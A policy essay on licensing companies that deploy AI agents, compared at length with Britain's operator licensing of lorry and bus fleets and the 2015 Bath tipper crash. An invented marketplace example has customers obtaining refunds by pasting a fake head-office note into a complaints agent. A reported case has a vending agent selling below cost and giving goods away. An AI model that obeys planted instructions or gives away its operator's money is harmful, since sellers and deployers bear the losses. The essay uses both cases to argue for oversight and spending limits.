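# Licensing the companies that deploy AI agents: lessons from commercial fleets

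## What licensing a deployer of AI agents would mean

An operator licence permits a company to run a commercial fleet. It is separate from the vehicle approvals that manufacturers obtain and from the drivers' own licences. A regulator that has lost trust in a haulage company can therefore shrink its fleet or close it down, even when every lorry is sound and every driver is qualified. Most companies that deploy AI agents need no such licence. Whether they should need one, and whether licensing would reduce the harm their agents do, depends first on what these companies control.

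### What a deployer controls

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending payments or changing records, with little or no human approval of each step. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a language model as a "copilot" that produces content on request, and an agent as an "autopilot" that plans how to reach a goal and uses tools such as search engines and spreadsheets. But a language model that drafts a letter in a chat window can also send it once someone connects the model to the company's mail system.

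The developer builds the underlying model, and the deployer puts an agent to work under its own authority. A deployer might be a retailer whose agent answers complaints or a clinic whose agent books appointments. Often another company turns the model into a finished product. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, follow European Union law in calling that company the system provider. One company can fill all three roles.

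Kolt borrows a test case in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. May the agent use any platform it likes? When must it ask for consent? May it hand work to other agents, and how would anyone notice trouble and step in? The developer's training settles some of this in a general way, for instance by making the model likelier to refuse outright fraud. Much of the rest falls to the deployer, who decides:

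- which tools the agent has, for instance whether it can only look up orders or can also refund them;
- which data it can see, from a single order to the whole customer file;
- how much it can spend, per transaction and per day;
- which actions wait for a person's approval, and whose;
- what the company records about the agent's actions, and how long it keeps the records;
- who can stop the agent, and how quickly.

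A deployer that buys a product with some of these already set is deciding to accept them. A company may also have agents it has lost track of. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* recommends recording the purpose, owner, model, data access and tools of every agent, including those that teams installed without going through central purchasing.

The limits and checks a company places on an agent can greatly affect how much harm it does, as an invented example shows. Alder and Birch are online marketplaces that use the same agent, running on the same model, to settle customers' complaints. The independent seller pays for every refund. Alder lets the agent refund up to £50 on its own, sends anything larger to a clerk, and has a manager review the refunds every morning. Birch has no limit and no review. Customers then discover that they can get a refund on goods that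 arrived in perfect order by pasting in a fake note from head office. Suppose 40 people a day try this at each firm. At Alder they can take £50 each, or £2,000 in all, before the manager finds 40 near-identical notes the next morning and switches refunds off. At Birch they take £300 each, or £12,000 a day, until the sellers check their statements at the end of the month, by which time £360,000 has been lost.

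The model has the same flaw at both firms, but the loss at Birch is 180 times larger. That loss also falls on sellers who had no say in how Birch set up the agent. If Birch had paid for the refunds itself, it would have had enough reason to impose a limit without a regulator.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an agent run an office vending machine. The agent lost money, selling novelty metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later Anthropic tried again with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved a good deal. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Good results in one workplace did not carry over to another, which suggests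 that a test on the developer's premises is not enough. The episode is weaker evidence for spending limits and daily reviews, because Anthropic changed the model and the oversight together and did not compare a tightly supervised agent with a loosely supervised one.

### Four instruments

A government that wanted to protect Birch's sellers could approve the product, license the company, keep a register, or leave the sellers to claim damages afterwards.

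Product approval means that someone tests the agent, or the model inside it, before deployers can use it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer give an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent acts with no more than a stated degree of independence. The outside body would then run its own tests and issue a certificate. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a certificate that could lapse after a serious incident or when the system changes beyond its approved scope.

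Tests like these might catch the fake-note trick before any marketplace installed the agent, which is better than anything a deployer does. But if the testers miss it, the regulator can only withdraw the product, which takes the agent away from Alder as well as Birch. A certificate could also specify how deployers must use the agent, including refund limits. Somebody would then have to check each deployer, and the approval would be close to a licence for the company.

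Licensing in the strict sense is government approval that people or companies must obtain before they engage in a specified activity, often by demonstrating some competence. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition and counts deploying AI systems among the activities a government could choose to license. The regulator would ask Birch who reads the refunds, what the limit is and who can switch the agent off. If the answers were inadequate, the regulator would refuse a licence or grant one for small refunds only. If Birch later dropped the controls it had promised, the regulator could reduce, suspend or withdraw its permission without affecting Alder. The weaknesses are that the regulator learns little about the model and has to carry out inspections to make sure a company's answers stay true.

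Registration requires much less than licensing. The company tells the regulator which agents it runs and does not wait for approval. Registration alone would not have prevented any of the refunds at Birch, but it would let the regulator find and warn every other marketplace using the same agent. Where the law bans unregistered use, the regulator can also remove a company from the register, which makes registration more like licensing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering the agents themselves, so that systems within the scheme would reject any agent, or copy of an agent, without an entry. A registrar could then revoke one agent's entry, but the scheme would not make Birch add the controls it lacked.

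Liability applies after the harm, when the sellers sue and a court orders Birch to pay. A judge may also order Birch to stop, but there is no permission for a regulator to withdraw. The prospect of damages gives a company a reason to set limits in advance, without forms or inspectors. Liability works badly when each seller has lost too little to justify a lawsuit, when Birch has no money left, or when everyone can blame someone else. The last of these is a current concern with agents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is scattered among the companies that built the model, assembled the product and put it to use.

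### Who has asked for AI licences

Most proposals have targeted developers. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the development of advanced AI systems. Guha and colleagues list other proposals made around the time of his testimony. Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren wanted a commission with licensing powers over dominant technology platforms, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted licences and registration for advanced or high-risk models.

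Later proposals followed the same pattern. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's plan for Britain, proposes three licences: one for training models above a threshold of computing power, one for large data centres, and one for applications built on a licensed model. The application licence would cover the developers of applications, not the companies that deploy them. Approval would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable, so Birch's agent would be approved.

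*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, November 2026) describes a US bill under which a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits to laboratories working on "advanced" AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models, which amounts to product approval. By contrast, a White House executive order of June 2026 invites laboratories to share models with federal evaluators voluntarily, and according to the Hoover Institution, its text forbids reading it as authorising mandatory licensing.

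The New York State Assembly's *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025) is a bill with many features of an operator licence. It would require a licence to "operate" a high-risk AI system in the state. The secretary of state could refuse an applicant for lack of "character and general fitness", revoke a licence for breaches, and suspend one for up to 30 days without a hearing. Each operator would need an ethics and risk board of at least five people, none of them its own officers or directors. But the bill defines an "operator" as whoever distributes the system and controls its development, or, for publicly accessible code, the platform that hosts it. A marketplace that only buys an agent does not fit that definition, yet the ban covers any "person" who operates a system, so if the bill became law, courts would have to decide whether the marketplace needs a licence. Legilist's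 bill-tracking entry, *A 3356*, shows the bill in committee, with no action since January 7, 2026.

Some people have also suggested licensing users the way drivers are licensed. A person would take a short course and pass a test before using an advanced system, and deployers would have to check that they had done so.

Very few people have proposed licensing deployers as companies. The nearest proposal is Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, an essay in an online newsletter. Agents that handle high-value transactions or negotiate with outsiders would have to be tied to a corporate licence, whether the company built or bought them. A company with 100,000 agents would not need 100,000 licences, and an agent that reads job applications would need none. The framework is meant to make clear which company an agent belongs to, so that the company cannot disown what the agent did. Bovell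 acknowledges that it is back-of-the-envelope. It has no test of whether a company is fit to run agents, and a threshold based on the value of single transactions could miss Birch, whose sellers lost their money £300 at a time.

### For and against adding deployers

The argument for licensing deployers as well rests on what they decide. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around a model or system will probably miss risks that arise when companies deploy agents in real settings. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* opposes licensing altogether, but one of its complaints is that licensing only the largest developers would be especially inadequate.

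The most practical objection is the number of deployers. Hacker and Holweg (2026) quote a Deloitte figure that 75% of organisations intend to deploy agents by 2028, while only 21% have a mature framework for governing them. Deloitte sells advice on this subject, so the exact numbers may be unreliable, but the general picture is believable. If it is right, licensing could improve governance at many organisations, but there would be too many deployers for any regulator to interview them all. A workable scheme would have to exempt the great majority of agents and concentrate on those that can seriously harm people outside the organisation.

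Expertise is scarce too. Guha and colleagues point out that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, and that a licensing agency with usable standards would take months or years to set up. This is a weaker objection to licensing deployers than to licensing developers, because an inspector doesn't need a PhD to find out that Birch has no refund limit. Judging whether supervision works is harder. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring can cope with agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. A manager can read 40 refunds each morning, but with 40,000 the review becomes a formality, and an inspector would have to be able to recognize that.

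Licensing could also reduce competition. Brookings calls a licence inherently anti-competitive, and Guha and colleagues cite estimates that occupational licensing can cut employment and raise prices without necessarily improving quality. They add that the companies asking for licences may be the ones that gain. A large retailer can hire a compliance department, while a shop with three employees may give up on agents, including harmless ones.

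Finally, many deployers already hold a licence for something else. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) proposes governing AI applications by default through each industry's existing laws. Officials have begun to rely on those laws. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reported that Britain's financial regulator warned technology firms in November 2026 that some providers of agents may need its authorisation. The same month, a California official insisted that licensing rules still apply to companies that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026). This seems a nearly decisive argument against a new licence for banks, since they already have a licence to lose and a second would add mostly paperwork. An online marketplace may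 have none, so the case for a new licence is much stronger there.

### Why commercial fleets

Nobody has yet run a general licensing scheme for deployers of AI agents, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Commercial road fleets are a good source because many companies run them, from owners of a single lorry to national bus groups, and hardly any of these companies build their own vehicles. When maintenance is poor or drivers are overtired, the people hurt are often other road users, who never chose the company. Regulators have also judged such companies for decades, in Britain through the operator licence for lorries and buses, leaving a long public record of what they required, when they acted and how some companies evaded regulation.

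The comparison with lorries has limits. A deployer can copy an agent a thousand times in an afternoon, and a developer can replace the model behind every customer's agent overnight. An inspector can stop a lorry at the roadside and look underneath it, but cannot check an agent that way. Another difference makes the deployer matter more than the haulier does. On the road, the manufacturer is responsible for the vehicle's design and the driver for the driving. An agent is something like vehicle and driver in one, supplied from outside, and the deployer may be the only party that sees what it does all day.

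## How Britain licenses lorry and bus operators

A company in Great Britain that uses lorries over 3.5 tonnes needs an operator's licence, unless a legal exemption applies. So does a company that carries passengers for payment in vehicles built for nine or more passengers. Independent regulators called traffic commissioners grant these licences. One of them, the Senior Traffic Commissioner, issues guidance that the others must take into account. The official *Goods vehicle operator licensing guide* lists the main aims of lorry licensing as using vehicles safely, keeping competition fair and protecting the area around lorry yards. Fair competition matters because a haulier that skips repairs can undercut one that pays for them.

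The office of traffic commissioner dates from about 1930, and the Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain (2025) described it in their 2024-25 annual report as entering its 95th year. The Public Passenger Vehicles Act 1981 now governs bus and coach licences, and the Goods Vehicles (Licensing of Operators) Act 1995 governs lorry licences. Licensing is older than the 1995 Act, since commissioners still take account of licensing offences under Acts of 1960 and 1968. European directives of the 1990s added the rule that a person with certain convictions automatically loses their good repute.

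Take an invented company, Rowan Haulage, which has two directors and wants to run ten lorries, carrying furniture for shops within Great Britain.

### Which licence Rowan needs

Rowan needs a standard licence because it will carry other people's goods for payment. A national one is enough if its lorries stay in Great Britain. A builders' merchant delivering its own bricks could apply for a restricted licence, which has easier entry tests. Some businesses are borderline. A firm that removes sewage may need only a restricted licence if it treats the waste itself, but may need a standard one if it takes the waste to somebody else's plant.

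| | Standard licence, lorry or bus | Restricted lorry licence | Restricted bus licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Carrying goods or passengers for payment | Carrying the company's own goods | Running small vehicles, usually as a sideline |
| Test of character | Good repute | Fitness to hold a licence | Good repute |
| Qualified transport manager | Required | Not required | Not required |
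| Funds for the first vehicle | £8,000 | £3,100 | £3,100 |
| Funds for each further vehicle | £4,500 | £1,700 | £1,700 |

*TC Annual Report 2024 25*, from the Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain, lists 66,222 goods licences in issue, covering 376,044 vehicles. Nearly half of the licences, 32,543, were restricted, but these covered less than a quarter of the vehicles. There were also 5,280 bus and coach licences, with 87,992 discs in issue, one for each vehicle in use.

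About half of licensed lorry operators have no duty to appoint a qualified manager. These restricted operators are exempt because they carry only their own goods, although their lorries can do as much damage as those carrying other people's. The Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain acknowledge that the lack of a qualified manager can leave gaps in compliance and weaken oversight. They describe a restricted operator in the West Midlands that had run more vehicles than its licence allowed and kept no written maintenance records. Its director pleaded ignorance, but the commissioner did not accept this.

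### Good repute

Good repute means that a commissioner "can trust you to run your transport business safely and legally", in the Senior Traffic Commissioner's words. The Senior Traffic Commissioner's *Statutory document 1*, which interprets the law on repute, explains that a commissioner must find that an individual lacks good repute if they have more than one conviction for a serious offence, or more than one for a road transport offence.

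An offence is serious if it is punished with more than three months in prison, a fine above £2,500, or a community order with more than 60 hours of unpaid work. Two fines of £3,000 would be enough, even if neither had anything to do with transport. Road transport offences count whatever the punishment, and include breaking the limits on drivers' hours, overloading, and breaching vehicle safety law.

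The compulsory rule covers individuals, such as a sole trader or a transport manager. With a company such as Rowan, the commissioner has to use judgement. The law allows commissioners to consider any matter, but they must take into account relevant convictions of the company, its directors, employees and agents. The guidance mentions dishonesty, poor staff training, debts avoided through insolvency, lorries that hit bridges, and what the company did to put things right. None of these factors leads automatically to action against a licence.

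Convictions normally stop counting after a time, which can be as little as 12 months after a fine. But the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from commissioners' decisions, has ruled that commissioners may look back as far as they need to at an operator's earlier inquiries and regulatory action.

Rowan must also disclose the records of its directors, of other companies they have run and of any parent company. Otherwise, a haulier with a bad history could register a new company and apply the next day with a clean record. The commissioners report a case from March 2025 in which an applicant in the West of England failed to mention an earlier licence, surrendered in questionable circumstances. The commissioner concluded that the new application was an attempt to carry on the old business without fixing its problems. A search for revoked licences alone would have missed the earlier licence because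 the operator had surrendered it.

In another case, licensing staff found that companies linked to an applicant owed substantial debts. The applicant had not disclosed its history of insolvency, and the commissioner found it unfit. Both cases show that the rule can work, but also that the application form is not enough on its own, because the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave things out. The police can formally object to an application, but the Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain complain that they still see too few objections where an applicant's repute is in doubt.

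### Money for repairs

Rowan must also show professional competence, for which it names a qualified transport manager, and financial standing, which means access to enough money to run its lorries safely. For ten lorries on a standard licence the sum is:

£8,000 + (9 × £4,500) = £48,500

A builders' merchant with ten lorries on a restricted licence would need £3,100 + (9 × £1,700), or £18,400.

A new applicant normally proves this with bank statements showing the average balance over 28 days. For an existing operator the period is three months, which makes it harder to pass by borrowing the money for a single day. Agreed overdrafts can count too, but Rowan's lorries and buildings do not, because the company must generally be able to get the money within 30 days.

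Rowan keeps the money, and nobody reserves it for people its lorries might injure. The money is meant to keep the company from putting off repairs when business is bad. A standard operator that falls short can ask for up to six months to recover, though the commissioner may refuse. One operator in the West of England received only a formal warning after its vehicle struck a bridge, but it lost its licence because the cost of the accident left it unable to meet the financial test.

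### The yard

An operating centre is where a company normally keeps its vehicles when they are not in use. A government guide, *Operating centres*, explains that the applicant must show that the site is large enough, has safe access and is in an environmentally acceptable location. If Rowan does not own the yard, it must show that it has permission to use the site.

Rowan must advertise its application in a local newspaper within 21 days before or after applying. If it doesn't, the commissioner must refuse the application without considering its merits, according to the Senior Traffic Commissioner's *Stat Doc 4 Operating centres Comparison*. Neighbours who think the lorries would spoil the use or enjoyment of their land have 21 days from the notice to write in. Bus operators do not have to advertise.

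Formal opposition is rare. In 2024-25, the Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain decided 4,637 applications for new goods licences and recorded opposition to 74 new applications. They issued 113 new licences with environmental restrictions.

### What the licence holds Rowan to

Undertakings are promises recorded on the licence, and breaking one is a ground for action. They can be very specific. For example, the bus licence in *Travel Express Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* (Upper Tribunal, 2026) included an undertaking to carry out roller brake tests, which measure braking force, every 12 weeks. An inspector can use the test printouts to check whether the operator kept that promise, but could not check a vague promise to take safety seriously.

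Rowan may pay a garage to inspect its lorries, but it remains responsible for their condition. The Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain say that some operators mistakenly believe this duty passes to the garage. Under a similar rule, a marketplace would remain responsible for its AI agent even if another company supplied it.

Commissioners can ask for further undertakings when they have doubts. The Traffic Commissioner's *Decision for M and M Catering Supplies Ltd (OH2061924)* describes a company that agreed to keep its transport consultant, replace its vans with newer ones and commission an independent audit by the end of July 2025. The audit arrived on time and showed multiple failings. A second audit, which reached the commissioner eight months later, on 31 March 2026, showed that many of them remained, and the commissioner called the company to a hearing.

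The licence also limits how many vehicles the company can run. If Rowan wants an eleventh lorry, it must apply to change the licence, and it will need another £4,500 and enough room in the yard. The limit lets a commissioner check whether the company can look after a larger fleet before it has one. In 2024-25 commissioners decided 6,798 applications for changes significant enough to require publication, some of them unrelated to fleet size, and refused 166. Lorry operators must also add each vehicle they acquire to the licence within a month and display a disc on the vehicle. Bus operators do not have to list individual vehicles in the same way.

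Finally, Rowan must report certain changes within 28 days, including a new director or transport manager, a conviction of a director or member of staff, insolvency, a move to another yard, and anything else that affects its repute or finances. It must also report a change of company number, so it cannot transfer its lorries to a new legal entity without disclosing it. In one case from the South East, the commissioner revoked a licence after the seller of a transport business handed over the login details for its licence account along with the business.

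The weakness of the reporting duty is that it relies on the operator to come forward, so somebody also has to check. At a hearing in the East of England, a director admitted that the company had failed for years to add vehicles to its licence.

### The decision

Rowan can expect an answer in about seven weeks. Goods applications took an average of 31 working days in 2024-25 and bus applications took 34, against a target of 35. The *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) of the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), the government body that inspects lorries, gives newer averages of 35 days for goods and 42 for buses. The averages leave out applications that went to a hearing. For lorries, the count also stops when the applicant receives an interim licence, which lets it start work before the full decision, so some final decisions take longer than the time recorded. New bus operators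 cannot get an interim licence, and the commissioners have asked for a change in the law so that they can.

Commissioners refused 515 of the 4,637 new goods applications they decided in 2024-25 (11%) and 129 of the 462 bus applications (28%). Some applicants fail over paperwork, so these figures do not show how many dangerous companies commissioners kept off the road. In *Wembley Hire Ltd (t/a Choice Cars) v The Traffic Commissioner* (2026), the Upper Tribunal found no legal error in the refusal of a company that had not supplied an original qualification certificate when the commissioner's office asked for it. The figures also exclude companies that never applied because they expected to fail.

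### Choosing which lorries to stop

Once Rowan's lorries are working, DVSA's examiners and the police can stop them at the roadside. The examiners can also visit the company to see how it maintains its lorries. If an examiner finds a dangerous defect, they can issue a prohibition, which bans the vehicle from the road until the company has fixed it.

Examiners cannot inspect every lorry, so DVSA gives each operator a compliance risk score and concentrates on those with high ones. The score draws on roadside checks, site visits, annual vehicle tests and prosecutions. As DVSA explains, the basic calculation covers the previous three years:

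score = points for defects and offences ÷ number of encounters

More serious faults earn more points. *How your score can change*, another government guide, says a fault counts in full for 12 months, then for three-quarters, and for half in its final year. The scores place operators in a green, amber or red band, or in a grey one if DVSA knows too little about them. Rowan would probably start in the grey band.

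Suppose three years later DVSA has had eight encounters with Rowan's lorries and found one recent fault, worth 120 points. The score is 120 ÷ 8, or 15. The official *OCRS sample report* puts the amber threshold at 10 and the red at 25, although DVSA can change these at any time. Rowan would be rated amber. If nothing else changed, the fault would count for 90 points in its second year, and the score would fall to 11.25, still amber. In its third year it would count for 60 points, and the score would fall to 7.5, which is green.

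A firm with the same fault and only two encounters would score 60, well into the red band. Dividing by encounters stops a large fleet from looking bad because examiners see it often, but it makes small firms' scores erratic. This is a considerable drawback because the average goods licence covers fewer than six vehicles. One bad tyre may be weak evidence of how a two-lorry company is run, though it is still a reasonable ground for checking the company again.

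Operators can also earn a blue rating by joining a scheme called Earned Recognition. They must show through agreed performance measures that they consistently meet driver and vehicle standards, and in return examiners are less likely to stop their vehicles. Examiners can then spend more time on other companies.

The targeting was slow to have its intended effect. In 2025-26, DVSA stopped more high-risk vehicles than low-risk ones for the first time. The earlier pattern does not prove that the score was useless, because examiners may have met far more low-risk vehicles. DVSA also detected 28,837 serious defects and traffic offences in 2025-26, down from 31,824 the year before. The fall could reflect safer lorries or fewer checks.

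### Who inspects and who decides

DVSA's examiners can keep a lorry off the road, but only a commissioner can revoke an operator's licence. In one case from the North West, the commissioner proposed to revoke a licence within a year of granting it because the operator had too little money. The operator promised financial evidence and an independent audit, but sent them late. A roadside inspection then led to an immediate prohibition, and DVSA investigated the company's maintenance and rated it unsatisfactory. The commissioner revoked the licence after the operator ignored letters from both DVSA and the commissioner and did not attend the public inquiry.

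Under this arrangement, the officials who gather the evidence against a company do not also judge the case. Commissioners regard their role as judicial, and the company can appeal to the Upper Tribunal. The arrangement also lets a commissioner consider separate problems together. The roadside examiner saw one defective vehicle, but the commissioner could also consider the missing money and the late audit.

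The commissioners are not fully separate from DVSA, which employs their support staff. Until recently, those staff belonged to DVSA's enforcement directorate. They have since moved to their own unit, and the Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain expect the move to reduce the risk of a legal challenge over the commissioners' independence.

Commissioners also rely heavily on what enforcement officers send them. They have full powers to close down a bad operator, but can do little about one that nobody has inspected. The commissioner overseeing Scotland reported concern that officers were referring fewer cases, and pointed to the long distances between examiners in parts of the country.

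### The five-year review

Rowan must meet the entry tests for as long as it holds the licence, so a commissioner who learns of a serious problem in the second year need not wait until the fifth to act. Every five years, Rowan must also go through a continuation process and pay a fee. Bus operators confirm their details at the same interval, but most pay nothing. In 2024-25, the holders of 9,917 goods licences asked to continue and the holders of 1,983 did not, so about one in six of the licences due for review ended.

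## The named transport manager and the Bath lorry crash of 2015

To show professional competence, Rowan Haulage has to name a qualified transport manager, who runs its fleet from week to week. If the manager leaves and Rowan does not find another, it fails the requirement, even if all ten lorries are in perfect order.

### What the manager has to do

Transport managers usually qualify with a Certificate of Professional Competence. The Senior Traffic Commissioner also expects evidence of recent training from anyone whose certificate is more than ten years old, or who has not been named on a licence for five years. Managers need their own good repute, separate from the company's. If a commissioner finds that a manager has lost it, the manager is disqualified from running any licensed fleet.

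Besides holding the certificate, the manager has to manage the company's transport effectively and continuously. At Rowan this would mean making sure that each lorry goes for inspection on schedule, somebody repairs the faults drivers report, the drivers hold the right licences, and nobody drives for longer than the law allows. The manager should also audit these arrangements and deal with any problems.

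The guideline is for a transport manager to work two to four hours a week for a fleet of two vehicles, rising to full time for 30 or more. Rowan, with ten lorries, could have a part-time manager. It could use a qualified director, employ a manager, or hire an external one. An external manager's contract must be with the individual, not a consultancy, and should state the weekly hours. A commissioner can ask for proof that the manager works them.

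An external manager may serve at most four operators, with no more than 50 vehicles between them. These limits look generous. If 30 lorries take one person 40 hours a week, 50 would take about 67 hours at the same rate, and the manager might have to deal with four sets of owners, drivers and records. Commissioners can set a lower limit for a particular manager.

The company remains responsible for its lorries whatever the manager does. This puts the manager in an awkward position if the owner refuses to pay for repairs. The Senior Traffic Commissioner advises managers who cannot do their job to tell the operator in writing. If the owner still prevents them from managing properly, they may have to resign to keep their own repute.

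When a transport manager leaves, the company can ask for a period of grace, during which it may lawfully run its lorries without one. This can last up to six months, or nine if the manager has died or become physically unable to work. Commissioners usually allow three months at first, and they can refuse. A company that has no approved replacement by the end of the period may lose its licence. The Traffic Commissioner's *Decision for David Wrennall and Christine Wrennall trading as DC Wrennall OC1071909* records that another firm, Wrennall Brothers, lost its licence in March 2019 because it had not replaced a manager who left.

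### The crash

On 9 February 2015, two tipper lorries belonging to Grittenham Haulage, a small Wiltshire company, were travelling from a quarry through Bath. Matthew Gordon, the company's owner, drove the one in front. Phillip Potter, who was 19 and had started work there days earlier, drove the other, a 32-tonne Scania. According to the prosecutors' account in BBC News' *Bath fatal crash tipper truck 'had serious brake defects'*, Gordon stopped on Lansdown Lane, and Potter, coming down the hill behind him, found that his brakes had failed. He swerved to avoid Gordon's lorry and careered down the road. His lorry killed Mitzi Steady, who was four, and three men in a car: Philip Allen, Robert Parker and Stephen Vaughan. Mitzi's grandmother lost both her legs.

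Police, DVSA and Scania spent five days taking the lorry apart. A detective who was present said that two of the brakes did not work at all, one had very little force, and the rest were out of adjustment (quoted in Shone, *The Bath tipper case*, *Commercial Motor*, 2017). The police put the overall efficiency of the brakes at 28% (*Mechanic and company owner jailed following fatal tipper truck crash in Bath*, Bath Echo, 2017).

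The lorry had passed an inspection about three weeks before the crash. Grittenham had to check its lorries every six weeks, according to WorkNest, a consultancy that advises employers on safety, and it paid Peter Wood, a mechanic with no qualification for the work, £15 an hour to look after them. Nobody had properly tested the brakes on Potter's lorry for nine months, and the company's paperwork included none of the serious defects that investigators later found. The prosecution argued that if Wood had inspected the lorry in January at all, he had done it wholly inadequately.

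The drivers had noticed brake problems that the paperwork did not record. SHP's *Two men convicted of manslaughter after four die in tipper truck incident* reports that a man who drove the same lorry for six months in 2014 told the court the brake pedal had once gone straight to the floor. Potter had told his employer about a red brake light on the dashboard. BBC News' *Bath tipper truck crash* reports that, after the crash, Gordon told Potter not to mention that a brake warning light had been on.

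A transport manager should have put these facts together. The law required Grittenham to have one, but it didn't. Gordon told the jury he thought he had "six months grace" to find one, according to BBC News' *Bath death crash truck owner 'stayed away from paperwork'*. That suggests an earlier manager had left, but a company gets a period of grace only if it asks for one and a commissioner agrees. Gordon was doing the manager's job himself, without the qualification. He said the drivers would tell him about any problems in person or by text. He didn't know that he had to have the brakes tested four times a year.

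### What the regulator knew, and what it did

The traffic commissioner's office knew something about the gap, because it refused Simon Nicholls, whom Grittenham had nominated as its transport manager. Shone does not date the refusal, so it may have come before or after the crash. The office had good reason to be cautious. Nicholls had run an earlier haulage company, Flatlight, which once employed Gordon. While he ran it, his reputation was found to be severely tarnished at a public inquiry, the hearing at which a commissioner decides whether to grant a licence or act against one.

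The competence requirement exists partly so that unsuitable managers are turned down. But the refusal left Grittenham without a manager, which protects nobody unless the company also stops running lorries.

It is less clear that anyone in authority knew about the brakes. At an industry discussion after the trial, the magazine's publisher, Andy Salter, suggested that local firms like Grittenham could go undetected because they worked away from the main roads where DVSA carries out its checks. If so, the compliance risk score would not have helped much, because it depends on earlier encounters with examiners. Kevin Rooney, a traffic commissioner, pointed out that trade associations, unions and local authorities can object to new licences, but he had not received a single objection in five years.

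Another commissioner, Sarah Bell, took away Grittenham's licence in December 2015, ten months after the crash, and described "wholesale non-compliance". A year later a jury convicted Gordon and Wood of four counts each of manslaughter by gross negligence and acquitted Potter of every charge. In January 2017 the judge sent Gordon to prison for seven and a half years and Wood for five years and three months. He also banned Gordon for 12 years from being a company director.

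Nicholls, meanwhile, had applied for his own licence. After 18 months and two public inquiries, he received one in November 2016, the month Gordon's trial began, for three vehicles at the same farm that Grittenham had used. By May 2017 Rooney had revoked the licence. Nicholls had spent months running a vehicle that was not on it, and Rooney said he had shown a "woeful lack of knowledge". The regulator had every reason to examine Nicholls carefully, and did, but still made the wrong decision. Hearings can screen out some bad candidates, but they are a poor substitute for seeing how somebody runs lorries.

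It is unclear whether a proper transport manager would have prevented the crash. Gordon's ignorance of the brake tests is good evidence for requiring a qualification, because any competent manager would have known about them. A manager might also have wondered why the inspection sheets for a lorry that had done almost 450,000 miles never recorded a serious defect. But Gordon kept the lorry on the road even after employees told him that the brakes were faulty, so he may well have ignored a part-time manager too.

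### Managers in name only

Some companies have a manager on the licence who does little or none of the work. At RMK Haulage, a deputy commissioner found that the manager was "largely absentee" and had failed in the most basic parts of the job. The Traffic Commissioner's *Haulage operator loses licence following extensive failures* (2025) also reports that the company's director had created false maintenance records and passed them to the manager. A manager who visits the yard and looks at the lorries is more likely to notice that something is wrong than one who only reads what the director sends.

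In another case, the Traffic Commissioner disqualified a manager for a year because he had stayed on a licence after he stopped managing the fleet. A company needs a named manager to keep its licence, and until something goes wrong, neither the company nor the manager has much reason to tell the regulator that the manager has stopped doing the job.

The Upper Tribunal's *Pro Drainage Limited & Ors v The Traffic Commissioner for the Western Traffic Area* concerns a drainage company that got into trouble despite having two managers. One fell out with the owners and, by the time of the public inquiry, had not been involved in the operation for more than two years, though he said he still visited the yard and kept in touch with the garage. His name stayed on the licence until May 2024. The other joined as an external manager in November 2022.

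In the *Decision for Pro Drainage Ltd*, the Traffic Commissioner banned the absent manager indefinitely and expected the ban to last at least ten years. The commissioner also banned the external manager for 12 months and required them to shadow a competent manager for at least three months. The company and others appealed against the decision.

The weekly hours a manager declares are weak evidence. A regulator can use them to spot a manager who has obviously taken on too much, such as one who offers two hours a week to a fleet of 20, but not to learn what the manager does with the time. The results of the work are better evidence. The Traffic Commissioner's *Decision for CWM Transport Ltd OH2001165 and Transport Manager, Lisa Murphy* (2026) rests partly on a failure to manage drivers' hours. Trans.info (2026) reported that DVSA had also recorded one of the company's trucks on the road 467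 times in 58 days while it appeared to have no valid test certificate. A manager could have checked the certificate in a few minutes. Examiners who arrived unannounced issued prohibitions for four of the five trucks they checked.

### When the manager is also the boss and the driver

Andrew Tucker was the sole director, the transport manager and one of the drivers of TMA Haulage, a Somerset company with a licence for five vehicles. Each driver of a modern lorry puts a personal card into the tachograph, the device that records driving and rest. Tucker drove with a former employee's card in the device, so the record showed somebody else driving. According to the Traffic Commissioner's *Haulier faces licence revocation after director admitted tachograph fraud* (2026), Tucker did this three times in June and July 2025 and again in April 2026.

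A transport manager is supposed to catch this kind of fraud by comparing the cards with the people who were at work, but at TMA the manager was committing it. DVSA uncovered the fraud after receiving intelligence about second cards and analysing data from the vehicles. Tucker denied the allegations when investigators interviewed him but later admitted them.

Other small firms had similar problems. At DBM Haulage, the sole director was also the transport manager, and he once drove three hours and 40 minutes past the four-and-a-half-hour limit. The Traffic Commissioner's *On the sidelines* explains that he had kept no record of the time he spent managing. Frys Logistics also had a sole director who was its transport manager. In December 2015, the same month she acted against Grittenham, Bell revoked Frys Logistics' licence after concluding that the firm's disregard for the rules had contributed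 to the deaths of two cyclists. Cycling UK's *HGV operator loses licence after cyclists' deaths* reports that she barred the firm's director from acting as a transport manager for ten years.

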